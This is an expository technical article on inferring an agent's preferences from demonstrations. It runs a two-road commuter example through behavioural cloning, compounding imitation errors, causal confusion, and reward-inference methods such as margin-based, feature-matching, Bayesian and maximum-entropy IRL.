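# Inferring an agent's preferences from demonstrations in unknown stochastic environments, and using them to build better policies

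## The problem and the terms it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, an observer starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In a harder version, chance affects what follows each action, the observer does not know the odds, and the agent does not always act in its own interest. If the observer can still estimate the agent's preferences, it may be able to compute a way of acting that satisfies those preferences better than the agent's own behaviour does.

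As a small example, a driver commutes by one of two roads. The short road jams on 30% of mornings, at random, and the driver finds out only after turning onto it. A jam causes the driver an amount of dissatisfaction L. The long road never jams, but its extra time and fuel cause dissatisfaction c. Over many mornings, the driver takes the short road on 75% of trips. An observer wants to use that figure to learn about L and c and, if possible, to tell the driver how to commute better. On a much larger scale, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred route preferences from a large set of trips, using a model with hundreds of millions of states, and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality.

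### A trip as a decision process

The standard model for such situations is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The driver's states are the fork where the roads part, the jam, the clear short road, the long road and the destination. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. At the fork, "short" leads to the jam with probability 0.3 and to the clear road with probability 0.7, while "long" always leads to the long road. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so yesterday's jam does not change today's odds.

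The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and these numbers represent the agent's preferences. For the driver they are −L in the jam, −c on the long road and zero elsewhere. Adding up rewards step by step assumes that preferences are additive. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) mentions an agent who collects gold coins in a maze and whose utility is the logarithm of the number of coins it carries out. Each further coin is worth less than the last, so no fixed reward per coin adds up to the right total.

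A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Only the fork offers the driver a choice, so the driver's whole policy is "short with probability 0.75, long with probability 0.25". The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward of taking it in a given state and following a given policy afterwards:

Q(fork, short) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−L) = −0.3L

Q(fork, long) = −c

After the fork the driver has nothing left to decide, which keeps the sums short. In longer problems today's action affects tomorrow's options, and the optimal Q-value, which supposes the best possible choices from then on, satisfies a recursive equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

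Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. A commute is short enough that we can set γ to 1.

A policy's suboptimality is how much less expected reward it earns than the best policy for the same reward function. If the short road is better on average, the best policy takes it every time, and the driver loses 0.25 × (c − 0.3L) per trip.

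### What a 75/25 split implies

A driver who maximised perfectly would not split trips at all, except in the unlikely case that the two roads were exactly equal in value. A model of perfect maximisation therefore gives zero probability to what the observer has seen. Most work in the field repairs this with the softmax choice rule, under which better actions are more probable but worse ones still occur:

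π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The number β, the inverse temperature, measures how strongly choices follow Q-values. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity it approaches perfect maximisation. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another removes the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

ln [π(short) / π(long)] = β [Q(short) − Q(long)]

The driver's odds are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. With β = 1, the gap between the Q-values is the natural log of the odds, which is about 1.10, so c − 0.3L = 1.10. Many pairs of L and c satisfy this equation because both costs are unknown. A 90/10 split would have given a gap of 2.20, and an even split a gap of zero.

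One justification for this formula comes from economics. In the derivation that Rawat and Rust (2026) present in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each action carries an extra payoff that the agent sees and the observer does not, such as an errand that happens to lie along the long road. If these payoffs vary independently according to a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability that an action is the best one on a given day is exactly the softmax formula, with β equal to one over the scale of the hidden payoffs. On this account the driver never makes a mistake, whereas the other reading attributes the same randomness to the driver sometimes being careless or misjudging the roads.

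These two drivers produce the same observed split but need opposite advice. Suppose β = 1 and the observer recommends always taking the short road. A driver who takes the long road by mistake gains 0.25 × 1.10, or about 0.27 per trip. A driver who takes it only on mornings when it really is better loses ln(4/3), or about 0.29 per trip, by no longer responding to those hidden reasons. The observer can therefore improve on a demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour the observer watches) only if at least some of the randomness is error. When there are several decisions in sequence, the two readings also give different Q-values, because an agent who expects hidden reasons to turn up later has cause to keep its options open. The driver has no later choice after the fork, so the Q-values there are the same under both readings.

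### What the observer may not know

Both the driver's choice of road and the traffic are random. The driver takes the short road with probability 0.75, and that road is jammed with probability 0.3. The probability of a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions on one occasion, is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the dynamics' probabilities for the states that follow. The driver therefore takes the long road on 25% of trips, meets a clear short road on 52.5% (0.75 × 0.7) and sits in a jam on 22.5% (0.75 × 0.3). An observer who judged decisions by their outcomes would count that 22.5% against the driver, although the driver made the same choice when the short road was clear.

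A jam on one morning is no evidence about the driver's preferences, but the frequency of jams matters because the observer needs it to infer costs from choices. If L = 4 and the observer uses the correct jam probability of 0.3, the equation gives c = 2.30. An observer who believed that the road jams half the time would get c = 3.10 from the same trips, overstating the driver's dislike of the long road by about a third.

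So the observer may not know the reward function (L and c), the dynamics (the 0.3) or how well the demonstrator maximises reward (β). β matters even when the other assumptions hold. Without it, the observer can infer from the split only that β × (c − 0.3L) = 1.10. If β is 2, the gap between the roads is 0.55 and the driver's errors lose 0.14 per trip on average; if β is 0.5, the gap is 2.20 and the average loss is 0.55. The short road is better in both cases, but the gap and the loss are four times as large in the second.

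Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assumed known dynamics and inferred the reward and β. They expected an unknown environment to make the problem harder, less because of the inference than because it is difficult to find the best policy when the observer has only a probability distribution over possible environments. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) addresses this setting with algorithms that avoid estimating the dynamics.

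In their statement of the task, the observer has a set of trajectories, each a list of states and actions. The length of a trajectory may be random, and the observer knows its distribution. (If a task has the same chance of ending after every step, its expected utility is the same as that of an endless task with discounted rewards, which is one way to make sense of γ.) The demonstrator acts on some reward function ρ and is ε-optimal for it, meaning that its expected total reward V falls short of the best achievable V\* by no more than ε:

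V ≥ V\* − ε

The observer does not know the demonstrator's policy, the environment, ρ, or ε. The goal is to find a policy that does better than the demonstrator's at the same task, measured by the demonstrator's own reward.

ε-optimality is a looser condition than the softmax rule. It limits the total loss without saying which mistakes produce it, whereas softmax makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. With ε wholly unknown the condition excludes nothing, since any behaviour is ε-optimal for any reward if ε is large enough. Something further has to narrow the field, and Tossou and Dimitrakakis use the softmax rule for this when they come to the inference itself. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead suppose that the observer has an upper limit on ε for each of several demonstrators, and keep only the reward functions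 under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. They also fix the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the loss by ten as well and a limit on ε would otherwise mean nothing. Their method needs no theory of how mistakes arise, but somebody has to supply the limits.

### Where the question comes from

Decision theorists have long studied preference elicitation, which means finding out whether a person prefers one event to another, and by how much. They assume that a person choosing among gambles takes the one with the highest expected utility, and they infer utilities from those choices. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis present inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a form of preference elicitation in which the person makes a sequence of choices in a changing environment and the observer does not control which choices come up. Economists arrived at the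 sequential problem in the 1980s. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided when to replace each engine. Using ten years of monthly data on 104 buses, Rust estimated the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal, including the customer goodwill that Zurcher thought a breakdown would lose. In a footnote, Rust calls this the "inverse" of the usual problem, because it uses the observed replacements to infer both the objective and how engines deteriorate. Russell (1998) raised the question in machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell already saw that behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. Ng and Russell (2000) followed with three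 algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, all of which assume that the demonstrator is optimal. Economists and computer scientists have since been working on what Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes as exactly the same probabilistic model under different names.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care about this problem because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. A competent driver balances many considerations at once but would struggle to state exactly how much weight to give each one.

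### Predicting, matching and exceeding

An observer may want to predict the demonstrator's behaviour, match its performance or exceed it. The 75% figure is enough to predict the driver's next commute, but predicting behaviour in circumstances unlike any in the record requires knowing the demonstrator's preferences. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been high and has varied so little that past data alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would respond to tax changes. In the model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

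Matching a demonstrator means earning as much reward as the demonstrator does, by the demonstrator's standards, though not necessarily through the same actions. A method can aim for this by keeping its policy close to the demonstrator's. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that methods that guarantee such closeness will almost certainly do neither much worse than the demonstrator nor much better.

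If the long-road trips are mistakes, the observer has to recommend the short road every time to do better than the driver. Agreement with the driver's behaviour cannot confirm that this policy is better, because success is measured by a reward the observer never sees. Researchers therefore test their methods on artificial demonstrators, whose rewards they know. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generated random environments and reward functions, had a softmax agent act in them, hid the rewards from the inference method, and then scored both the agent and the inferred policy against the true reward. This check is not possible with a real commuter, whose L and c are unknown.

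## Copying the demonstrator directly

The simplest way to use a record of behaviour is to imitate it. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state, with the recorded state-action pairs as training examples.

### What cloning computes

The observer starts with n trajectories and a policy class, meaning a set of candidate policies (in practice, usually all the possible settings of a neural network). Each candidate assigns a probability to every action in the record, and the observer picks the candidate that makes the whole record most probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write this as minimising the logarithmic loss, summed over all recorded states and actions:

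Σ ln [1 / π(a | s)]

If the driver takes the short road on 75 of 100 trips, a candidate policy that takes it with probability p has a loss of 75 ln(1/p) + 25 ln(1/(1 − p)). This loss is smallest at p = 0.75, so the learned policy takes the short road on 75% of mornings.

The costs L and c don't appear in this calculation, and neither does the probability of a jam. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is the sum of a term from the policy and a term from the dynamics. The dynamics term is the same for every candidate policy, so it can't affect which one is chosen. An observer can therefore clone a demonstrator without knowing how the environment works. Language models are first trained by cloning too. As Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, predicting the next word of a text is a special case of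 cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action.

### How small errors add up

A low loss shows that the clone predicts the demonstrator's actions well in states the demonstrator visited. Once the clone acts for itself, its actions determine which states come next. If a clone driving a car drifts towards the verge, it reaches positions that a careful human driver never got into, so the demonstrations contain no example of how to recover.

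Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that the clone errs with probability ε at each step on the demonstrator's states (ε is an error rate here, not the limit on lost reward from the previous section). The task lasts T steps, and each step is worth at most 1. The probability that the clone has made at least one error by step t is at most εt. If it never recovers, it loses up to 1 at every step from the first error onwards, so its expected loss is at most

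ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound εT² is 10 out of a possible 100. If each error cost only the step on which it happened, the loss would be εT, or 0.1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a slightly finer version, which adds up the losses according to when the first error occurs. For these numbers the sum is about 4.9, so a clone that never recovers loses almost fifty times what its error rate would suggest. (The commute has only one decision, so the driver's clone is safe from this.)

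The best-known remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The clone acts, the demonstrator says what it would have done in each state the clone reached, and these answers are added to the training data. An observer with only a fixed record of demonstrations can't do this.

Foster and colleagues showed that the gap between the two approaches is smaller than people had thought. They consider the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a trajectory, rather than counting errors step by step. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. In the example it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which limits the loss to 9.5 out of 100. This barely changes the bound for a given ε, but ε itself can be smaller. The probability of any disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the task is,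 if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, and the clone uses one set of parameters for all time steps. The error per step is then lower on longer tasks, and the loss grows with T rather than T². In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall as a share of the available reward did not grow with T.

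The driver doesn't meet the first of these conditions, and neither does anyone who follows the softmax choice rule. For demonstrators who randomise, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories needed can still grow with T² in the worst case, which requires random choices with large consequences. A demonstrator who randomises only between actions of nearly equal Q-value is much easier to copy.

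The second condition often fails as well, because the demonstrator may see or remember something that the clone does not, or the network may be too small. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error can then depend on length again. Even if some policy in the class is close to the demonstrator's, the one with the lowest logarithmic loss can be further away by a factor that grows with T, and no other loss that adds up step by step avoids this. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong dependence on length when cloning experts in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence in similar tasks where the policy class fit the expert, which suggests that a poor fit causes more of the error than a shortage of data.

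Steering angles and motor speeds are continuous, so a clone almost never reproduces them exactly, and counting disagreements does not usefully measure its error. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with T, even in an environment that damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two environments with different dynamics, each with its own demonstrator, and too few demonstrations to show which environment the clone is in. Each demonstrator's behaviour is stable in its own environment and unstable in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but any smooth policy that imitates the demonstrator will be unstable in one of them. The result depends on the observer not knowing the dynamics, and it also applies to IRL methods that use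 only the demonstrations. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states.

Robot builders partly remedy this with action chunking, where the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes combining it with more exploratory demonstrations to counter the exponential growth of errors. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues measured the effect of chunking on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. Clones that chose one action at a time succeeded 68.9% of the time, and clones with chunking succeeded 89.2% of the time. Clones that chose each action from an observation several steps old did better still, at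 94.0%. Older observations help partly because the clone had accumulated less error when they were made.

### Cues that accompany an action without causing it

Some cloned policies predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly but fail as soon as they act. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it has no cue to start braking.

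To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of clones on the same demonstrations of Atari games and simple control tasks. One clone was also given the demonstrator's previous action. In Pong, that clone predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving study in which a clone given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it, but covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). People's actions change slowly, so the last action predicts the next one well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this failure the copycat problem.

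The problem persists with larger datasets. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) cloned a drone pilot, a planning program with information that the drone lacked, from about 5.5 million frames of simulated flight through forests. The clone's typical error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions. Lee then swapped inputs between frames to see which ones mattered. Swapping the last command changed the clone's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image or the destination changed it by 0.01. The clone was mostly repeating its last command and made little use of the image or destination. When Lee withheld the last command, the clone copied its measured speed instead. DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1% at best.

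In driving, *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a planner whose performance in simulation falls by nearly 10 percentage points when it receives extra information about its own car's state. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found a visual version of this problem in robots that follow written instructions. They trained several models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then paired each instruction with the other task's angle. One model, π0, attempted the task associated with the camera angle in 99% of these tests. SmolVLA, a smaller model trained on the same demonstrations, never did, so the data alone do not determine whether a model follows the camera angle. A training method that makes the task harder to infer from the image cut the rate at which π0 did so from 99% to zero and raised its success rate from zero to 48%. With a related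 model, π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs.

Researchers disagree about what to call this failure. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention earlier work that attributed it to a feedback-driven shift in the states the clone meets rather than to causal confusion. They consider the problem unsolved under either name, since each fix has been specific to one cue or has needed a demonstrator on call. Their own fix was to withhold the cue, which in their case was the action chosen by a robot's existing policy. They wanted a small module to learn corrections to that policy from moments when a person took over. They prove that a module that receives the policy's action as an input ends up relearning the whole task. Without that input, the module raised success at inserting a plug from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours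 of human data. Withholding a cue can fail when another input carries the same information, as it did with Lee's drone.

### Faults copied at the rate at which they occur

The logarithmic loss treats mistakes and good decisions alike. Foster and colleagues' guarantee compares the clone with the demonstrator, whom they do not assume to be optimal. If the driver's long-road trips are mistakes, the driver loses about 0.27 per trip on average (with β = 1, as before), and a perfect clone loses the same amount. More data only bring the clone's mistake rate closer to the driver's 25%.

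If the driver instead has hidden reasons for taking the long road, the clone does worse than the driver because it takes that road equally often but on arbitrary mornings. It loses 0.29 per trip by ignoring the reasons and another 0.27 by taking the long road when the short one is better, for a total of 0.56. Always taking the short road would lose only 0.29. Copying how often someone does something is therefore not enough to match their performance when the record leaves out what they were responding to.

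Lazzati and colleagues observed something similar when people controlled a robot to demonstrate opening a drawer. The demonstrators paused at the handle for several time steps before pulling, perhaps to make sure of their grip. A clone that acts only on the current state has no record of how long it has waited, so at each step it waits with some probability and otherwise moves. In tests, this made the clone depart from the demonstrated behaviour and enter unfamiliar states.

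The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that imitation is not generally meant to outperform the demonstrator, and that flawed demonstrators can pass on their errors. A clone does sometimes outperform its demonstrator. For instance, one that always took the driver's more frequent road would never take the long road, which is an improvement if those trips are mistakes. But the more frequent action is not always the better one. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes part of the gap between how well driving systems predict and how well they drive to noise in human trajectories, and its method takes some of its training signal from what the car perceives instead.

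Another response is to remove the bad demonstrations. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how each demonstration affects the trained policy's results and discards the harmful ones. In one test, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally otherwise. The original clone succeeded 44% of the time because it had learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally. After *CUPID* rebalanced the demonstrations, the success rate rose to 84%. Unlike plain cloning, the method needs information about the reward, because somebody must judge whether the robot succeeded.

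### Copying only the best runs

It is tempting to take a shortcut and judge each demonstration by how it ended, keep the best and clone those. Where the same actions always lead to the same result, this is reasonable. Where chance matters, it also selects for luck:

P(action | good outcome) ∝ π(action) × P(good outcome | action)

The driver's best possible outcome, a short road with no jam, happens on 52.5% of trips. A clone trained only on those trips always takes the short road, however costly jams are. If a jam costs 20 and the long road costs 2.30, the short road costs 6 on average. The driver's own 75/25 split costs about 5.08 per trip, so the filtered clone does worse than the driver it was supposed to improve on. The best policy would be to take the long road every day. A milder filter that discards only the jams gives a clone that takes the short road on about 68% of trips (0.525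 / 0.775), again regardless of the cost of a jam.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines this problem in methods such as the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high total. One test environment offers a certain reward of 1 or a choice of two gambles that can yield more or result in a loss. Because the highest totals come from winning gambles, asking for a high total favours gambling even when the certain reward is better on average. Another is a version of Connect Four in which the first player can always win by playing well. The opponent plays perfectly except for a small chance of failing to block the rightmost column, so the player can occasionally win quickly by stacking four pieces there. A learner that imitates the quickest wins will rely on that mistake.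 The paper's alternative, ESPER, groups trajectories so that the groups do not reflect luck, and conditions on the average reward in each group. For the driver, that would mean comparing 0.3L with c, but a clone has no estimate of either.

### What cloning does well

*Physical AI* (2026) reports that cloning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis add that cloning is usually faster to train than reinforcement learning, which may need millions of steps of trial and error.

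Cloning also requires no assumptions about how the demonstrator makes decisions. The estimate of 75% is correct whether the driver is careless or has hidden reasons, and whatever the value of β. Methods that infer a reward have to make such assumptions, and if they are wrong, a policy that maximises the inferred reward may be far from anything the demonstrator would do. Cloning avoids this problem because it doesn't maximise a reward. An observer with the wrong jam probability will misjudge the driver's costs, but the clone will still take the short road on 75% of mornings.

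## Inferring a reward when the environment is known

To estimate L and c, the observer has to infer costs from choices, which, unlike cloning, requires knowing what each choice leads to. We assume for now that the observer knows the dynamics exactly, including the 30% chance of a jam. The four main families of methods for this case differ in how they treat the demonstrator's mistakes and how they choose among the many answers that fit the demonstrations.

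### Rewards that would make the behaviour optimal

The oldest approach assumes an expert who never errs and looks for reward functions under which the observed policy is the best one. In every state, the expert's action must have a Q-value at least as high as that of any alternative. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition from Bellman's equation. If rewards depend only on the state, the immediate reward is the same for every action and cancels, so the actions differ only in the expected value of the next state. Once we fix the policy and the dynamics, that value is a linear function of the rewards. The condition for each alternative action a is

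(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is the list of rewards, P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, Pₐ is the corresponding matrix for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The inequalities are linear, so a standard solver can handle them.

For a driver who always takes the short road, the optimality conditions reduce to c ≥ 0.3L. The pair L = 10, c = 3 satisfies this, but so does L = 0, c = 0, because zero reward makes every policy optimal in any environment. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one would rule out zero reward, but L = 0, c = 0.001 would still pass. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and proposes choosing the reward function that most widely separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. One way is to maximise the total gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one,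 with a cap on the size of each reward.

Maximizing the margin gives a definite answer, but there is little reason to believe it. If c and L must each lie between 0 and 10, the gap c − 0.3L is widest at c = 10 and L = 0. The observer would conclude that jams don't bother the driver at all, but a driver who hated jams and hated the long road even more would behave the same way.

Assuming perfect choice causes more trouble. A perfect maximiser uses both roads only if c = 0.3L, whether the split is 75/25 or 50/50, so the observer learns nothing from the frequencies. Later margin methods still require the demonstrator's policy to earn more reward than any other, by a wider margin when the other policy differs more from it. As Rawat and Rust explain, real demonstrations are noisy and the features leave out things the demonstrator cared about, so there may be no reward function under which the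 demonstrator's policy clearly earns the most.

### Matching feature totals

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives up on recovering the true reward and aims only to perform as well as the demonstrator. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = w · φ. The driver's features are "in a jam" and "on the long road", with weights −L and −c. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

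μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The expected total reward is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward for any weights. If the totals are at most ε apart and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the rewards differ by at most ε.

The driver averages 0.225 jams and 0.25 long-road journeys per trip. Any policy with the same averages has the same average cost as the driver's, 0.225L + 0.25c, and the observer can be sure of this without knowing L or c.

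To find such a policy, the algorithm keeps a list of candidates. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every candidate by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the margin falls to ε. Suppose the list starts with "always short", which produces 0.3 jams and no long-road journeys. The driver has slightly fewer jams and more long-road journeys, so the first weights have a small penalty for jams and a large bonus for the long road. The best policy for those weights is "always long". The driver's totals are three quarters of the first candidate's plus one quarter of the second's, so no weights can favour the driver over both, and the algorithm stops. Choosing "always short" with probability 0.75 and "always long" with probability 0.25 each morning matches the driver's performance for every L and c, even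 though the only reward function the algorithm computed was one in which the driver enjoys the long road.

The number of demonstrations that guarantees this result depends on the number of features, k, and not on the number of states. To come within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

One of the paper's test environments is a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features and γ = 0.99, in which 30% of moves don't go as intended. By the formula, about 100,000 demonstrations are enough to keep the shortfall to at most 10% of the largest possible total with 95% probability, though fewer may also work.

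The guarantee depends on having the right features. If the driver also cares about scenery and no feature records it, the matched policy can do worse by an amount proportional to the largest reward the features miss. The theory guarantees that at least one policy on the list is about as good as the demonstrator, but doesn't identify it. The choice matters because, if L = 3 and c = 2, the reward per trip is −0.9 for "always short", −2 for "always long" and −1.175 for the driver's own mixture. The paper suggests asking a person to examine the policies.

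### A probability for each reward

Instead of choosing a single reward function, the observer can work out how probable each one is. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined a prior distribution over rewards with the softmax choice rule. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward function R after seeing the data is

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))]

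The product runs over the recorded state-action pairs, and the optimal Q-values Q\* depend on R. The observer supplies the dynamics, the prior and β, though Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis later inferred β too. The demonstrator can make mistakes, and the record need not cover every state. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and follows a fixed policy, which excludes deliberate exploration.

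Suppose the observer has 100 trips, 75 of them on the short road, and β = 1. With a flat prior on the gap c − 0.3L, the gap lies between 0.65 and 1.55 with a probability of about 95%. More trips narrow this range around 1.10, but they never determine L and c separately. Only the prior can do that, and reasonable-looking priors give strange results. A Laplacian prior, which favours rewards of exactly zero, makes L = 0 and c = 1.10 the most probable pair. Under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with the same spread for both costs, the most probable pair is L = −0.30 and c = 1.01, which would mean that the driver mildly enjoys jams. An observer who knows that jams are unpleasant has to include that knowledge in the prior.

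Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the margin method of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* picks the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. So the margin method's conclusion about jams came from an unstated assumption that most rewards are zero. A Bayesian can choose a different prior, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest one with peaks at high and low rewards for tasks with a few goal states. They suggest a prior that links neighbouring states for adventure games, where a locked door stops mattering once the player has the treasure.

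The experiments tested the method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were an agent that had not finished learning its task and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. With a flat prior, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than the margin method's, and the resulting policies lost less reward.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation. The formula has no simple solution, so the observer draws sample reward functions by a random walk, and each step needs the optimal Q-values for a new reward. Ramachandran and Amir shorten this step by starting from the previous step's optimal policy, which usually needs only small changes. They also prove that the walk converges quickly under a flat prior, but the proof treats the denominator of the softmax rule as a constant, although it changes with the reward. If it were constant, the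 most probable explanation of the driver's trips would be that neither road carries a penalty.

An observer who must act on the results needs only the average reward function. With known dynamics, a policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the policy with the highest expected value is the optimal policy for the average reward. The driver's adviser would compare 0.3 times the average L with the average c.

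### Maximum entropy

Many policies can fit under feature matching, and it gives the observer no principle for choosing between them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues choose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature totals, because it adds the least beyond what the data require. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. For two options, a 75/25 split has an entropy of 0.56 and an even split has the maximum, 0.69. If actions have deterministic results, the chosen distribution gives each path a probability proportional to exp(total reward).

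Chance complicates this. The 2008 method multiplies exp(total reward) by the probability of the chance events along the path. According to *A way to resolve ambiguity in choosing decision distributions during imitation learning*, this is an approximation that assumes random transitions have only a limited effect on behaviour. The driver has three possible paths, and with L = 3 and c = 2 their weights are:

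- short road, clear: 0.7 × exp(0) = 0.700
- short road, jammed: 0.3 × exp(−3) = 0.015
- long road: exp(−2) = 0.135

The short road therefore gets 0.715 / 0.850, or 84% of trips, whereas the softmax rule with these costs gives 75%. Only 2% of short-road trips in this model meet a jam, while the real figure is 30%. The formula makes unpleasant paths improbable whether the driver or the traffic is responsible, as if the driver could partly choose not to meet a jam.

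This gives the short road a value of ln(0.7 + 0.3 exp(−3)), about −0.34, whereas its expected value is −0.9. The first value cannot fall below ln 0.7, about −0.36, however bad a jam is, so an observer who knew that c = 2 could find no jam cost that explained the driver's 75%. An observer who instead knew that L = 3 would infer that c = 1.43, when it is actually 2. Rawat and Rust describe the error as a bias towards risk-seeking.

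Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected it. The agent chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far, so future states cannot influence earlier actions. Causal entropy counts only the unpredictability of the actions, given the states already revealed, and takes the dynamics as fixed:

H = E[−Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Maximising this while matching the feature totals gives the softmax choice rule, with Q-values that satisfy the soft Bellman equation. With β = 1, it has two parts:

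Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

The ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum where V has the logarithm of a sum. With γ = 1, the 2008 treatment of chance amounts to replacing the first line with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′)

Good outcomes dominate an average of exponentials, so this version always assigns a gamble a value at or above its expected value. The two versions agree when outcomes are certain. For the driver, the causal version assigns −0.9 to the short road and −2 to the long one, which gives the correct 75% probability of taking the short road.

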